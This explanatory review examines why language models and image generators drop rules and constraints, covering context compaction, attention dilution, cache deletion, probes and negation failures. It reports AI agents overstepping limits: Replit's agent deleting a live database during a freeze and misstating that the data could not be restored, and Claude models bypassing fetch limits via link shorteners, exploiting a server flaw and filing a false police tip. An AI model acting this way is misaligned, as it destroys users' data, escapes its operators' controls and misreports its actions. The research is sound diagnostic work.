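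Operators can avoid this problem by putting the rule in the system prompt, if their software leaves that prompt out of compaction. Chen's tests found no loss of rules placed there. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and by 33 when it came from a tool. The shop's ban on refund dates would be safe from this kind of loss in such a system prompt, but an instruction the owner typed in the middle of a job would not.

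### Keeping the rules outside the summary

Asking the summariser to preserve rules is the simplest remedy, but it helps only partly. Wang and colleagues added such a request to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the chats, where retention was lowest. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3 30B.

Results were much better when the summariser was no longer responsible for preserving the rules. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that should last beyond the current task. It adds each new rule to a list as one sentence. The software stores the list separately and attaches it to the end of every summary. Retention was 93.7% in the tool sessions, 95.1% in the research sessions and 90.3% in the chats. Compliance in the two-option test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

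The list probably works because the small model never has to choose between keeping a rule and keeping the state of the task. It also reads one message at a time, so a rule can't get lost among hundreds of emails. It did worst on rules about actions, the kind Yue gave, catching 88.2% and missing roughly one in eight.

Those scores count the rules that the list kept, but a list could also turn a one-off request into a permanent rule. The extraction prompt covers adding rules and skipping duplicates, but not removing a rule that the user has withdrawn. If Yue had later approved the deletions, a list that still included the instruction to wait would have been wrong.

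Chen tested a similar method, called pinning, in which the software copies the rules back word for word after every compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens, and agents using it broke no rules in 189 runs. They also completed 99% of permitted actions, so the rules had not made them refuse everything. In the inbox experiment, 13% of sessions still ended in a deletion after a reminder. Chen's agents may have done better because they faced a single clear request, while the inbox agent had to hold back over many steps. As with reminders in long conversations, the rule needs to be in context, but the model may still not follow it.

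### Summaries that add rules

A summary can also add a permission or restriction that nobody stated. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for such additions in summaries by two small open models. The tasks were simulated office and coding work, with an exact record of which actions were allowed. Qwen3 8B added unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of its summaries and unsupported permissions in 0.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases checked only the summaries that a program had flagged.

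False permissions are more dangerous than invented restrictions, which mostly risk needless requests for confirmation. In one task, a colleague approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but a sentence in the summary still described the approval as valid. The agent made the change in two of four reruns, and in none when Chu replaced that sentence with neutral filler. Across 120 reruns of such cases, the same replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7, though the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 of 48. Chu's planned test found no clear effect of removing invented restrictions.

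One cause was a vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence about where such requirements come from reduced the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. The agents still asked for approval about as often as before when they needed it.

### Failures that compaction may not explain

Agents also break rules they have not lost. In the best-known case, in July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes.

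When Lemkin questioned it afterwards, the agent said that it had panicked when database queries came back empty and had violated an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval. This admission does not prove that the agent knew the rule and ignored it, because Lemkin's question had supplied the rule. According to Tom's Hardware, he had asked whether it deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then did, which is another reason to doubt its account.

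The published accounts do not attribute the deletion to compaction, but it remains a possible cause because Lemkin found the deletion on the ninth day of his experiment. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened. Meanwhile, the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Such measures protect the data whether the agent has lost the rule, misread it or overridden it. Yue's agent and the one in the inbox experiment had no comparable barrier, because their deletion commands ran without separate approval.

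Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) offers clearer examples of models working around a limit that they could still see. Published in October, it describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
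- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool that fetches web pages

A model that uses a link shortener because its tool has blocked an address is responding to the block, so it can hardly have forgotten it, and a better summary would not have helped. The form submission is harder to classify. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. That was plainly wrong, but it doesn't show that anyone had given the model a rule against it.

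Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, another restriction that works whether or not the model follows instructions.

These reports can't show how often agents lose or break rules, because they cover failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and they don't give the number of comparable sessions in which the agent followed its rules. A silent failure with minor consequences would rarely reach a newspaper. Yue's post drew nearly ten million views partly because of her job, and the view count doesn't show whether her experience was typical.

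The reports provide almost as little evidence about causes. An investigator would need to see the agent's context just before the first deletion, including any summary, to tell whether the rule was lost or overridden. Wang and colleagues had kept the summaries from their inbox experiment, so they could establish that the rule was missing in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions and present in the other two.

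## Measurements inside language models

When an agent breaks a rule that is still in its context, the transcript rarely shows why. Researchers who have a copy of the model can record how much weight the rule received, or train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether it will comply. They can also change part of the computation and see whether the model behaves differently. Only this last method tests causes directly, because a model may give a rule little weight and still break it for some other reason.

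### Attention dilution

A common explanation for dropped rules is attention dilution, the idea that a longer context leaves less weight for each rule. To produce the next token, each attention head compares the current position with every earlier token and gives each one a score *s*. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>)

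Suppose a token in a rule scores 5 points higher than each of *n* other tokens. Its weight is *e*<sup>5</sup>/(*e*<sup>5</sup> + *n*), which is 13% when *n* is 1,000, 1.5% when *n* is 10,000 and 0.15% when *n* is 100,000.

A trained model can avoid this by giving the rule a larger lead. When the text grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, the lead has to rise from 5 to 9.6 to keep the rule's weight at 13%. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the length. It also analyses a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that irrelevant text doesn't reduce the rule's weight.

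Each layer of a model also has many attention heads, and the model may follow the rule even if only a few of them give it a high weight. Later tokens can carry the rule forward too. When the model processes a customer's question that comes after the rule, its internal state at the question may reflect the rule, in which case the heads don't need to attend to the rule's original words.

Training affects how much attention is available for the content of a model's context. Models learn to give a large share of their attention to attention sinks, usually the first few tokens of the context, which absorb weight when nothing else is relevant. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model gave 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context after ordinary fine-tuning, and 41.4% after training with a method designed to counter dilution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token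 Context?* (2026) points out that a sink that takes half the attention does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because more tokens share the rest.

The best evidence for dilution comes from tests of finding information. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failures to find the right document in contexts of up to a million tokens to dilution. One remedy it studies multiplies every score by *c* × ln *N*, where *N* is the number of tokens and *c* is a constant. The rule token's lead of 5 in the example then becomes 5*c* × ln *N*. If *c* is 0.2, the token keeps about half of the weight at any context length.

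Dilution explains dropped rules less well, because models drop constraints even from prompts of a few hundred words, where there is little other text to dilute them. In SEQUOR, models followed late replacements about as well as first-turn constraints, although dilution depends on the total length of the context and should therefore also affect rules stated late in a long conversation. Gamage's padding did not consistently lower Mistral's compliance, and COMPLEXIF found no effect of distance in its shorter conversations.

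Wang and colleagues' compaction experiments fit dilution better, since their model followed a rule less reliably when it was far back in a long history than when it came just after a short summary. But both the context length and the rule's position changed in that comparison, so it's unclear which mattered.

### Why early text might have more influence

Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. The first token is therefore available to every other token. Its influence compounds over the layers because later tokens draw on it both directly and through the tokens in between.

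For example, suppose a text has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to. The table gives the share of the third token's state that comes from each original token.

| Attention layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the first token's share of cumulative attention approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. Common methods of encoding position counteract this by favouring nearby tokens within each layer. The proof covers a simplified network with one head per layer and no residual connections, which carry each token's state from layer to layer.

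*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives how strong the early advantage would be before any training. For a network with *H* layers and no residual connections, the influence of text at relative position *x* (0 at the start, 1 at the end) is:

(ln(1/*x*))<sup>*H*−1</sup> / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, every position has equal influence, but with two layers, text 1% of the way into the prompt has 6.6 times the influence of text at the midpoint.

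In real models, influence doesn't collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds residual connections to the analysis and predicts that influence is spread broadly across the input, often in a U shape, with the start and end strongest. In 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence than those of the attention-only theory.

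*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) also provides some evidence that the mask is a cause of the bias. When models looked up a value in a list of 50 key-value pairs, altering the mask in earlier layers changed how later layers distributed their attention.

None of this work measured whether models follow rules, and an instruction can influence a model's internal state without being followed. Training can also offset a tendency that exists before it, and the shuffling experiments on recent models found no general advantage for any position. The theory doesn't explain why two sizes of Llama 2 favoured opposite ends of a word list. The first tokens of a chat are also usually formatting markers or the system prompt, so a bias toward them would do little to help the model follow the first of five conditions in a user's email request.

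### Decay over a conversation

The idea that attention to a system prompt fades over a conversation comes largely from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". After each round, they asked one copy a test question and used a program to check whether the answer still followed that copy's system prompt. Compliance fell noticeably within eight rounds. The copy also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

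The researchers looked for a cause in the smaller Llama 2 7B by tracking the share of attention that went to the system prompt. Their published example follows one attention head through 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the growing number of tokens were the only cause, the share would have fallen steadily with every token. They suggest that the model's own words stay close to the system prompt in its internal representation, while the other speaker's words introduce new material. They report that attention and compliance fell together, but say this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

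They then tested the idea by raising the system prompt's share of attention from π to π<sup>*k*</sup>, with *k* between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This improved compliance in Llama 2 70B but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. For the same loss on that test, it did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt, but repetition did better in later rounds, where fading attention should do the most harm.

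Another possibility is that models copy the pattern of earlier replies. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested this by giving models an instruction followed by up to 50 prewritten assistant replies that violated it, such as replies in a different language from the one requested. Compliance ranged from 1% to 99% across 13 models. Such a wide range is hard to explain by conversation length, so how a model was trained probably matters more. Copying would also explain why Llama 2 took up its partner's instructions, and why correcting a model's earlier replies improved its later ones in SysBench.

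The two explanations overlap because a model copies earlier replies by attending to them. *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* treats instruction following as a competition between the instructions and patterns in the rest of the context. It proves, within its theoretical model, that more attention to the instructions makes them harder to override.

### Steering attention toward the rules

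If low attention causes models to drop rules, raising it should help. PASTA, an early method from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), lets the user mark part of a prompt, then shifts the attention of selected heads toward that part. To choose the heads, it steers each one separately on small training sets and keeps those that help most across tasks. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that this search takes about two hours.

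Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, skip the search and steer every head in every layer, but only when the marked rules receive less than a target share of attention. If the current share is ψ and the target is ψ*, Spotlight adds ln(ψ*/ψ) to the score of each rule token. For example, if the rules receive 2% of attention and the target is 10%, adding ln 5 multiplies their part of the softmax sum by five, which raises their share to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.98), or 9.3%.

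They used a target of 10% on seven open models. The table shows the all-constraints rate on IFEval for five of them.

| Model | No steering | PASTA | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 32% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 44% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 45% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49% | 52% | 55% |

Spotlight raised the rate by an average of about 8 points across all seven models, and PASTA raised it by about 1. The paper reports average relative gains of 26% in the all-constraints rate and 17% in the per-constraint rate, but these figures match the gains for Qwen2.5 3B alone. The averages across all seven models are about 18% and 12.5%.

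The scores without steering are also strangely low. Llama 3.1 70B met 57% of individual constraints, but *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.6% for the same model on the same benchmark, also with the looser check. Venkateswaran and Contractor used another model to rewrite the prompts so that the constraints were separate from the task. If the rewriting made the prompts harder to follow, some of Spotlight's gain may only offset that added difficulty.

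Steering also reduced the average drop in accuracy over five-turn conversations from 18.2% to 9.3%. In one comparison, restating the instructions at every turn cut the decline from about 20% to about 5%.

Steering too strongly causes side effects. At an extreme target, the model's text became incoherent. In tests where the system prompt told models to refuse harmful requests, a higher target also made them more likely to refuse harmless ones, such as how to "blow up on social media". PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless request. Most users can't steer a model this way, because it requires access to the model's attention computation.

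A gain from steering doesn't prove that low attention caused the original failures, because a stronger signal might also help a model follow a rule it dropped for another reason. *Who is In Charge?* describes an attempt to steer a model's internal state so that it would follow the system prompt over the user. The steering instead strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, and changes in random directions raised compliance too.

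Spotlight needs a similar control, in which the software boosts irrelevant text by the same amount, but Venkateswaran and Contractor leave that to future work. They do show that not every disturbance helps, because steering one head or all the heads in a single layer often made Llama 3.1 8B worse. The gains were largest for constraints on structure and format, small for wording, and absent for qualities such as being supportive.

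### Reasoning that draws attention away

In COMPLEXIF, reasoning helped models satisfy demanding constraints, but *When Thinking Fails* found that it hurt performance on easier ones. When Li, Yu and colleagues told 14 models to reason step by step before answering, 13 met fewer constraints on IFEval. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The stronger models lost much less, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet falling from 90.6% to 90.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%.

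The researchers read the cases where reasoning made a difference. Reasoning helped with formatting and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then overlooked a simple limit, or when the model added something meant to be helpful, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

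They attribute part of the harm reasoning does to compliance to reduced attention to the constraints. For each answer, they measured average attention to the words in the prompt that stated the constraints, with and without prior reasoning. Reasoning usually lowered this attention. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average drop was larger when reasoning reduced compliance than when it improved compliance, especially in the early and middle layers.

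This evidence is only observational, and the measure counts attention to the constraint in the prompt but not to a copy of it in the reasoning. A model that writes "the reply must be under 100 words" in its reasoning and then attends to that sentence would appear to ignore the constraint. Simple dilution of attention is an unlikely cause, because the length of the reasoning had no meaningful correlation with compliance.

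The most consistent of the four remedies was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that decides when the model should reason. It recovered much of the loss, and Llama 3 8B rose to 69.7%. But most models still did slightly worse on IFEval than when they never reasoned, so for easy constraints it would have been simpler to turn reasoning off. These results are from 2025, and many of the models were small and had not been trained to reason.

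### Deleting stored attention data

Researchers have stronger evidence about cause when they remove a model's access to a rule and then restore it. To avoid repeating work, the software that runs a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed. The keys determine a token's attention score, and the values hold the information the token passes on. This KV cache grows with the context, so some systems delete entries to save memory. Unlike compaction, this leaves the text in the context unchanged, but the model can no longer attend to the tokens whose entries were deleted.

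Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five methods of deleting parts of the KV cache on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. As they deleted more of the cache, compliance fell much faster for some constraints than for others. For example, the models almost always followed a rule to answer in a particular language when the cache was nearly complete, but quickly began to break it as more was deleted.

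The researchers then studied system prompts with two parts: a ban on revealing the prompt, followed by an instruction about how to write the reply. When much of the cache was deleted, the models usually still followed the writing instruction but began to reveal the prompt when asked. Records of the deleted entries show that several methods had removed far more of the ban than of the writing instruction, which explains the difference. One of them, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and deletes everything in between, so it removed most of the ban before it reached the instruction at the end. When the researchers swapped the two parts, compliance with the writing instruction fell quickly instead, although the pattern didn't reverse exactly.

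To test this explanation, they deleted the same total number of entries but took an equal fraction from each part. Their score averaged the gain in compliance with the writing instruction and the reduction in leaked text, on a scale where 1 would be a complete change. For Llama 3, the score improved by 0.22 with StreamingLLM and by less than 0.05 with the other four methods, and some of those smaller gains were within the margin of error. Protecting the key sentence of the ban from deletion had similar benefits.

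The prompt and the amount of deletion stayed the same, so the choice of deleted entries must have caused the difference. A method called K-Norm deleted entries fairly evenly but still performed badly because it chose the wrong tokens within each part, so an even split isn't enough by itself.

The experiment explains a failure that would not be visible to the user or in the transcript. It covered only cases where the software compresses a fixed prompt in advance, so it provides little evidence about models that run with a complete cache.

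### Whether internal states predict compliance

If a model's internal state showed that it was about to drop a constraint, software could intervene before the model wrote anything. *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal in four small models. The researchers paired five kinds of constraint, such as including or avoiding keywords, with the same 100 tasks. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the model would follow the constraint from its state just before it began its response.

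The researchers scored the probe by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with kinds of constraint it had seen in training, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on kinds it had not. The probe may just have been recognising the kind of constraint. For example, if a model nearly always includes required keywords but often fails to avoid forbidden ones, a probe could predict success fairly well by telling the two kinds apart.

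*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shows how much such shortcuts can contribute. It gave Llama 3.1 8B two conflicting instructions and used probes to predict which one the model would follow. The best probe scored 0.97, but a predictor that used only surface features of the prompt came within 17 points of it. The model's internal state added information, but much less than comparing the probe with guessing would suggest.

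Heo and colleagues also changed the models' states along the direction their probe had found. Success rates rose by 2 to 6 points, while changes in random directions lowered them by 2 to 8. The direction therefore has a small causal role. It varied more with the phrasing of a prompt than with task difficulty, which fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that rewording a constraint can greatly change compliance.

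A later study, *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026), seems to contradict the idea of an early signal. The researchers trained probes on nine kinds of instruction in three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The probes did no better than guessing before the response began, but their accuracy rose sharply once it was under way. The researchers conclude that models monitor constraints while writing and plan little beforehand.

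The experiment could not have detected planning, because the researchers created each failure by pairing a prompt with a correct response to a different prompt, such as a 20-word sentence for a request for five words, instead of using the models' own failures. The model's state before the response was therefore the same whether a good or a bad response followed, so no probe of that state could have predicted which would follow. High probe accuracy during the response shows only that the state reflects a mismatch between the text and the prompt, not that the model uses this information to correct itself.

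The study gives better evidence on whether one general mechanism handles all constraints, and its results suggest that models use different internal features for different constraints. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on all nine kinds of constraint was right 72% of the time, while probes trained on one kind each averaged about 76%. The single-kind probes also transferred poorly to most other kinds. Heo and colleagues' probe similarly failed on new kinds of constraint. A single warning signal for any dropped constraint is therefore unlikely to work.

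Neither study used prompts with several constraints, so they can't show how constraints interfere with each other. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* comes closer. It identifies attention heads that represent the task a prompt asks for, and finds that some failures occur when representations of competing tasks weaken the signal for the right one. Such competition would not require a long context. It could help explain why the models Harada and colleagues tested met each constraint less often when the prompt contained nine others, but nobody has yet tested this explanation on such prompts.

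### Which explanations have causal support

The table ranks the explanations by how well experiments that changed something support them as causes of dropped constraints.

| Explanation | Best evidence from an intervention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software removed the rule or its stored data | Restoring the rule, or protecting its cache entries, improved compliance | Applies only when something has been removed |
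| The model copied earlier replies | Correcting earlier replies improved later ones | The effect varies greatly between models |
| The rule received too little attention | Boosting attention raised the all-constraints rate by about 8 points | No control that boosted irrelevant text |
| Constraints competed with each other | Adding constraints made each one harder to meet | The internal mechanism is untested on such prompts |
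| The rule was in a bad position | Changing the causal mask shifted attention in a lookup task | Recent models show no consistent effect on rules |
| Length alone diluted attention | Padding lowered compliance in some tests | It had no effect or the opposite effect in others |
| Reasoning drew attention away | None that changed attention | A correlation, shown mainly in one small model |

Rana's finding that the last layers determine whether the model outputs a banned word is also based on an intervention, but it applies only to bans and to one 7-billion-parameter model.

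Almost all the internal measurements come from small or old models. The measurements showing that attention to system prompts fades come from Llama 2 7B (2023), and the main attention measurements on reasoning come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The cache experiments used 2024 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Spotlight tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, also from 2024 or earlier. Outside researchers can't examine the internals of closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer open models such as Kimi K3 have changed the attention mechanism, so the older measurements may not apply to them.

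The two best-supported explanations don't fit the kettle email, because the prompt was short, no software had removed any of it, and there were no earlier replies to copy. The remaining explanations are low attention to the photo request and competition from the other four conditions. No published measurement separates these two in a current model.

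## Experiments with image generators

Suppose the shop owner also wants a picture for the website and asks a text-to-image model, which draws from a written description, for two red kettles to the left of a blue teapot, on a table without cups. The model has to get a count, two colours, a position and an absence right. It may return an attractive picture with one kettle and three cups and, as with the email, give no warning. Image generators share some causes of failure with language models, but they can also drop conditions in ways that have no equivalent in text.

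### How a prompt becomes a picture

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, studied Stable Diffusion, an open model that draws a picture in four steps:

1. A text encoder converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions.
2. The software fills a small grid, which stands for a compressed version of the picture, with random noise.
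3. A network removes the noise a little at a time, typically over 50 steps. At each step, cross-attention lets every patch of the grid draw on the encoded prompt. Each patch spreads a total weight of 1 over the prompt's tokens.
4. A decoder expands the finished grid into a full-size picture.

Other generators handle the third step differently. FLUX.2 follows a straighter path from noise to picture, which can take fewer steps, and Hunyuan Image 3.0 predicts the picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) points out that none of these designs explicitly represents a condition such as "exactly four objects". The model has to approximate it through a learned mapping from words to pixels.

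An image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder can lose the last clauses of a long prompt before it starts drawing, because the encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. Benchmarks may not show this failure. In *GenOlympiad*, for example, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) set the encoders to take in the whole prompt where possible and left out any prompt that still didn't fit.

The encoder can also link an adjective to the wrong noun. In "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the numbers that represent "cat" should include information from "blue". If they also include information from "yellow", the generator may draw a yellow cat. CLIP is prone to this error because it often treats a caption as a loose collection of words. It can also rate a picture of a cat alone as a close match for the caption "a cat and a dog".

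An object can be missing from an image even when the prompt's encoding represents it well, because cross-attention doesn't require any image patch to attend to it. When Stable Diffusion was given a prompt for a cat and a frog and drew only the cat, the attention map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. Chefer and colleagues call this failure catastrophic neglect.

### Missing objects in simple prompts

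Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement*, measured how common neglect was in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They took 80 everyday objects and had GPT-3.5 combine them into 3,160 prompts with two objects and 3,160 with three. They judged by hand whether each picture matched its prompt.

| Objects in the prompt | Wrong pictures | Share of wrong pictures with a missing object |
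|---|---|---|
| One | 2.5% | 100% |
| Two | 50.4% | 93.4% |
| Three | 86.0% | 94.0% |

In all the other wrong pictures, the model had blended several objects into one. The prompts combined objects without asking for particular counts, colours or lettering, so other kinds of failure had little chance to occur. GPT-3.5 did add some interactions between the objects, but the paper reports no errors in these, so the researchers may not have counted a wrong interaction as a failure. The result therefore doesn't show that missing objects account for 94% of image errors in general.

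Stable Diffusion got 50% of two-object pictures and 14% of three-object pictures right. If it had drawn each object correctly 97.5% of the time regardless of the others, it would have got about 95% and 93% right, so the objects interfered with one another even in very short prompts.

### From two concepts to eight

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of conditions further. Its prompts start with one object and add one to seven more concepts, such as another object, a colour, a number, a texture or a position. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and answered a yes-or-no question about each concept in the resulting picture. DALL·E 3, the best of the eight models, met every condition in 83% of prompts with one added concept and 8% of those with seven. The table's counts include the starting object.

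| Concepts in the prompt | Individual concepts DALL·E 3 got right | All concepts right, predicted from that rate | All concepts right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 85% | 83% |
| 4 | 83% | 47% | 50% |
| 8 | 71% | 6% | 8% |

The predictions assume independent failures and come close to the measured results. If the individual rate had stayed at 92%, DALL·E 3 would have got all eight concepts right in about 51% of pictures. Harada and colleagues found the same pattern in writing tasks.

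The 8% score depends on the judge. DALL·E 3 scored 18% on the same test when DeepSeek-VL was the judge instead of GPT-4o, and human raters also gave the eight-concept pictures scores well above GPT-4o's. Both AI judges ranked DALL·E 3 first and found a steep decline.

The kind of concept also mattered. With one added concept, DALL·E 3 always got colours and styles right, but it succeeded on only 75% of numbers and 61% of spatial relations. Wu and colleagues suggest that training data is part of the reason. They checked 1,000 captions from LAION-5B, a large collection of pictures used to train generators, and 882 of them mentioned an object. Of these, 476 mentioned a colour but only 20 mentioned a spatial relation. The average caption covered fewer than three kinds of concept, so training on them would rarely include a description as dense as the hardest prompts.

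### What current generators still get wrong

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Scores on GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions, have since risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. Some of the remaining failures are scoring errors. *EPIC* (2026) re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval's program had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7%) met the prompt. GPT-5.5 may have been lenient, but *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a harder replacement, also warns that a fixed automatic judge becomes less accurate as generators change.

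GenOlympiad uses 801 prompts that its designers made as hard as they could. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with the needle pointing at the setting sun. A judge model first answers easy questions about the picture. For most of the hard questions, it then marks the evidence, for instance by drawing a box around each die, and a program does the counting. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes every question.

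Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model, had the highest strict score of the dedicated image generators, at 23.9. It scored 41.5 on text, where a task might require 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation", but only 17.1 on quantity and precision and 11.2 on spatial and three-dimensional reasoning. FLUX.2 dev, the open model with the best partial-credit score, had a strict score of 3.5. These scores may be too high, because Hu and colleagues dropped a task whenever the judge could not mark the evidence. This can happen when lettering is unreadable or objects overlap, and such pictures are more likely than most to be wrong.

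*NumBench* (2026) tested nine image generators on counts from 1 to 100 and found that high counts led to missing or merged objects. It attributes much of the shortfall to objects colliding when they are placed without coordination, and finds that an organised layout reduces it.

Abdoli and colleagues tested more ordinary requests, using the 48 hardest descriptions from a collection of real photographs. Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro) scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Both lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes. Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored about 65. They garbled lettering more often, and Ideogram also left out requested elements.

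The ranking at the top of that test is uncertain. A Gemini model judged the pictures, which might favour Google's generator, and some of its verdicts were inconsistent. It marked the sign in FLUX.2's picture of a mailbox as reading exactly "1118 PRINTERY RD." but also penalised the picture for garbled lettering on the same sign. Without that penalty, the picture would have scored 61 instead of 50.

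Image generators now draw simple colours fairly reliably, but still struggle with simple relations between objects. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven configurations of open models, which drew a requested colour correctly in 85.0% of pictures. They placed one object near to or far from another as requested in only 45.8%, and in front of or behind it in 41.7%. The comparison slightly favours colour, because the relation prompts needed two objects and the colour prompts needed one.

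The kettle picture is much easier to draw than 23 dice, and a leading generator would probably draw two kettles and a teapot in the right colours. The owner should be more careful about the teapot's position and the cups.

### Prompts that say "no"

CLIP handles negation badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, which includes a test where models choose a picture's caption from four options. Most CLIP models scored at or slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and larger versions did no better. On one set of pictures, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described what was there, but 3% of the time when the correct caption described what was missing.

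A score of 3% is far worse than guessing. The models often chose a caption that denied something plainly visible, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. They apparently matched the word "dog" to the picture and ignored "not". Training on millions of captions with negation helped, although the paper gives the improvement in accuracy as 28% in one place and 40% in another.

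NegBench tests how models match pictures with text, so it can't show what a generator will draw. Some newer generators have also replaced CLIP. Sana, for example, uses the language model Gemma 2 as its encoder, according to *CCG Diffusion* (2026). If a weak encoder were the only problem, such generators might handle negation well.

In direct tests, recent image generators still often draw things they are told to leave out. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with versions that asked for the negated thing. People judged pictures from two recent open models, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image, for 300 pairs, and saw the negated thing in 87.3% of the pictures that should have left it out. The models both drew the thing when asked and left it out when told to in only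 6.2% of cases.

Besides missing objects, those pairs included negated properties, such as "an unlit lamp", and odd requests, such as pyramids "hidden from view". The raters also disagreed fairly often. But the failure rate is too high for these problems to explain most of it.

The researchers scored the closed models automatically. Three vision programs gave each picture a confidence rating for whether the thing was present, and the researchers subtracted the rating for the negated prompt from the rating for the positive one. A perfect model would score 1. On the same 1,200 pairs, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. GPT-Image-1.5 was clearly better, but the scores make all the models look worse than they were. One of the three programs gave nearly the same rating to almost every picture, and people found about 12 times as many full successes as the automatic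 method did.

The open models responded most to negation expressed as an opposite word, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", and least to "no" or "not". They mostly drew a lamp whether the prompt asked for one or said "no lamp". They almost never drew an object only when told to leave it out, so they don't seem to take "no lamp" as a request for a lamp.

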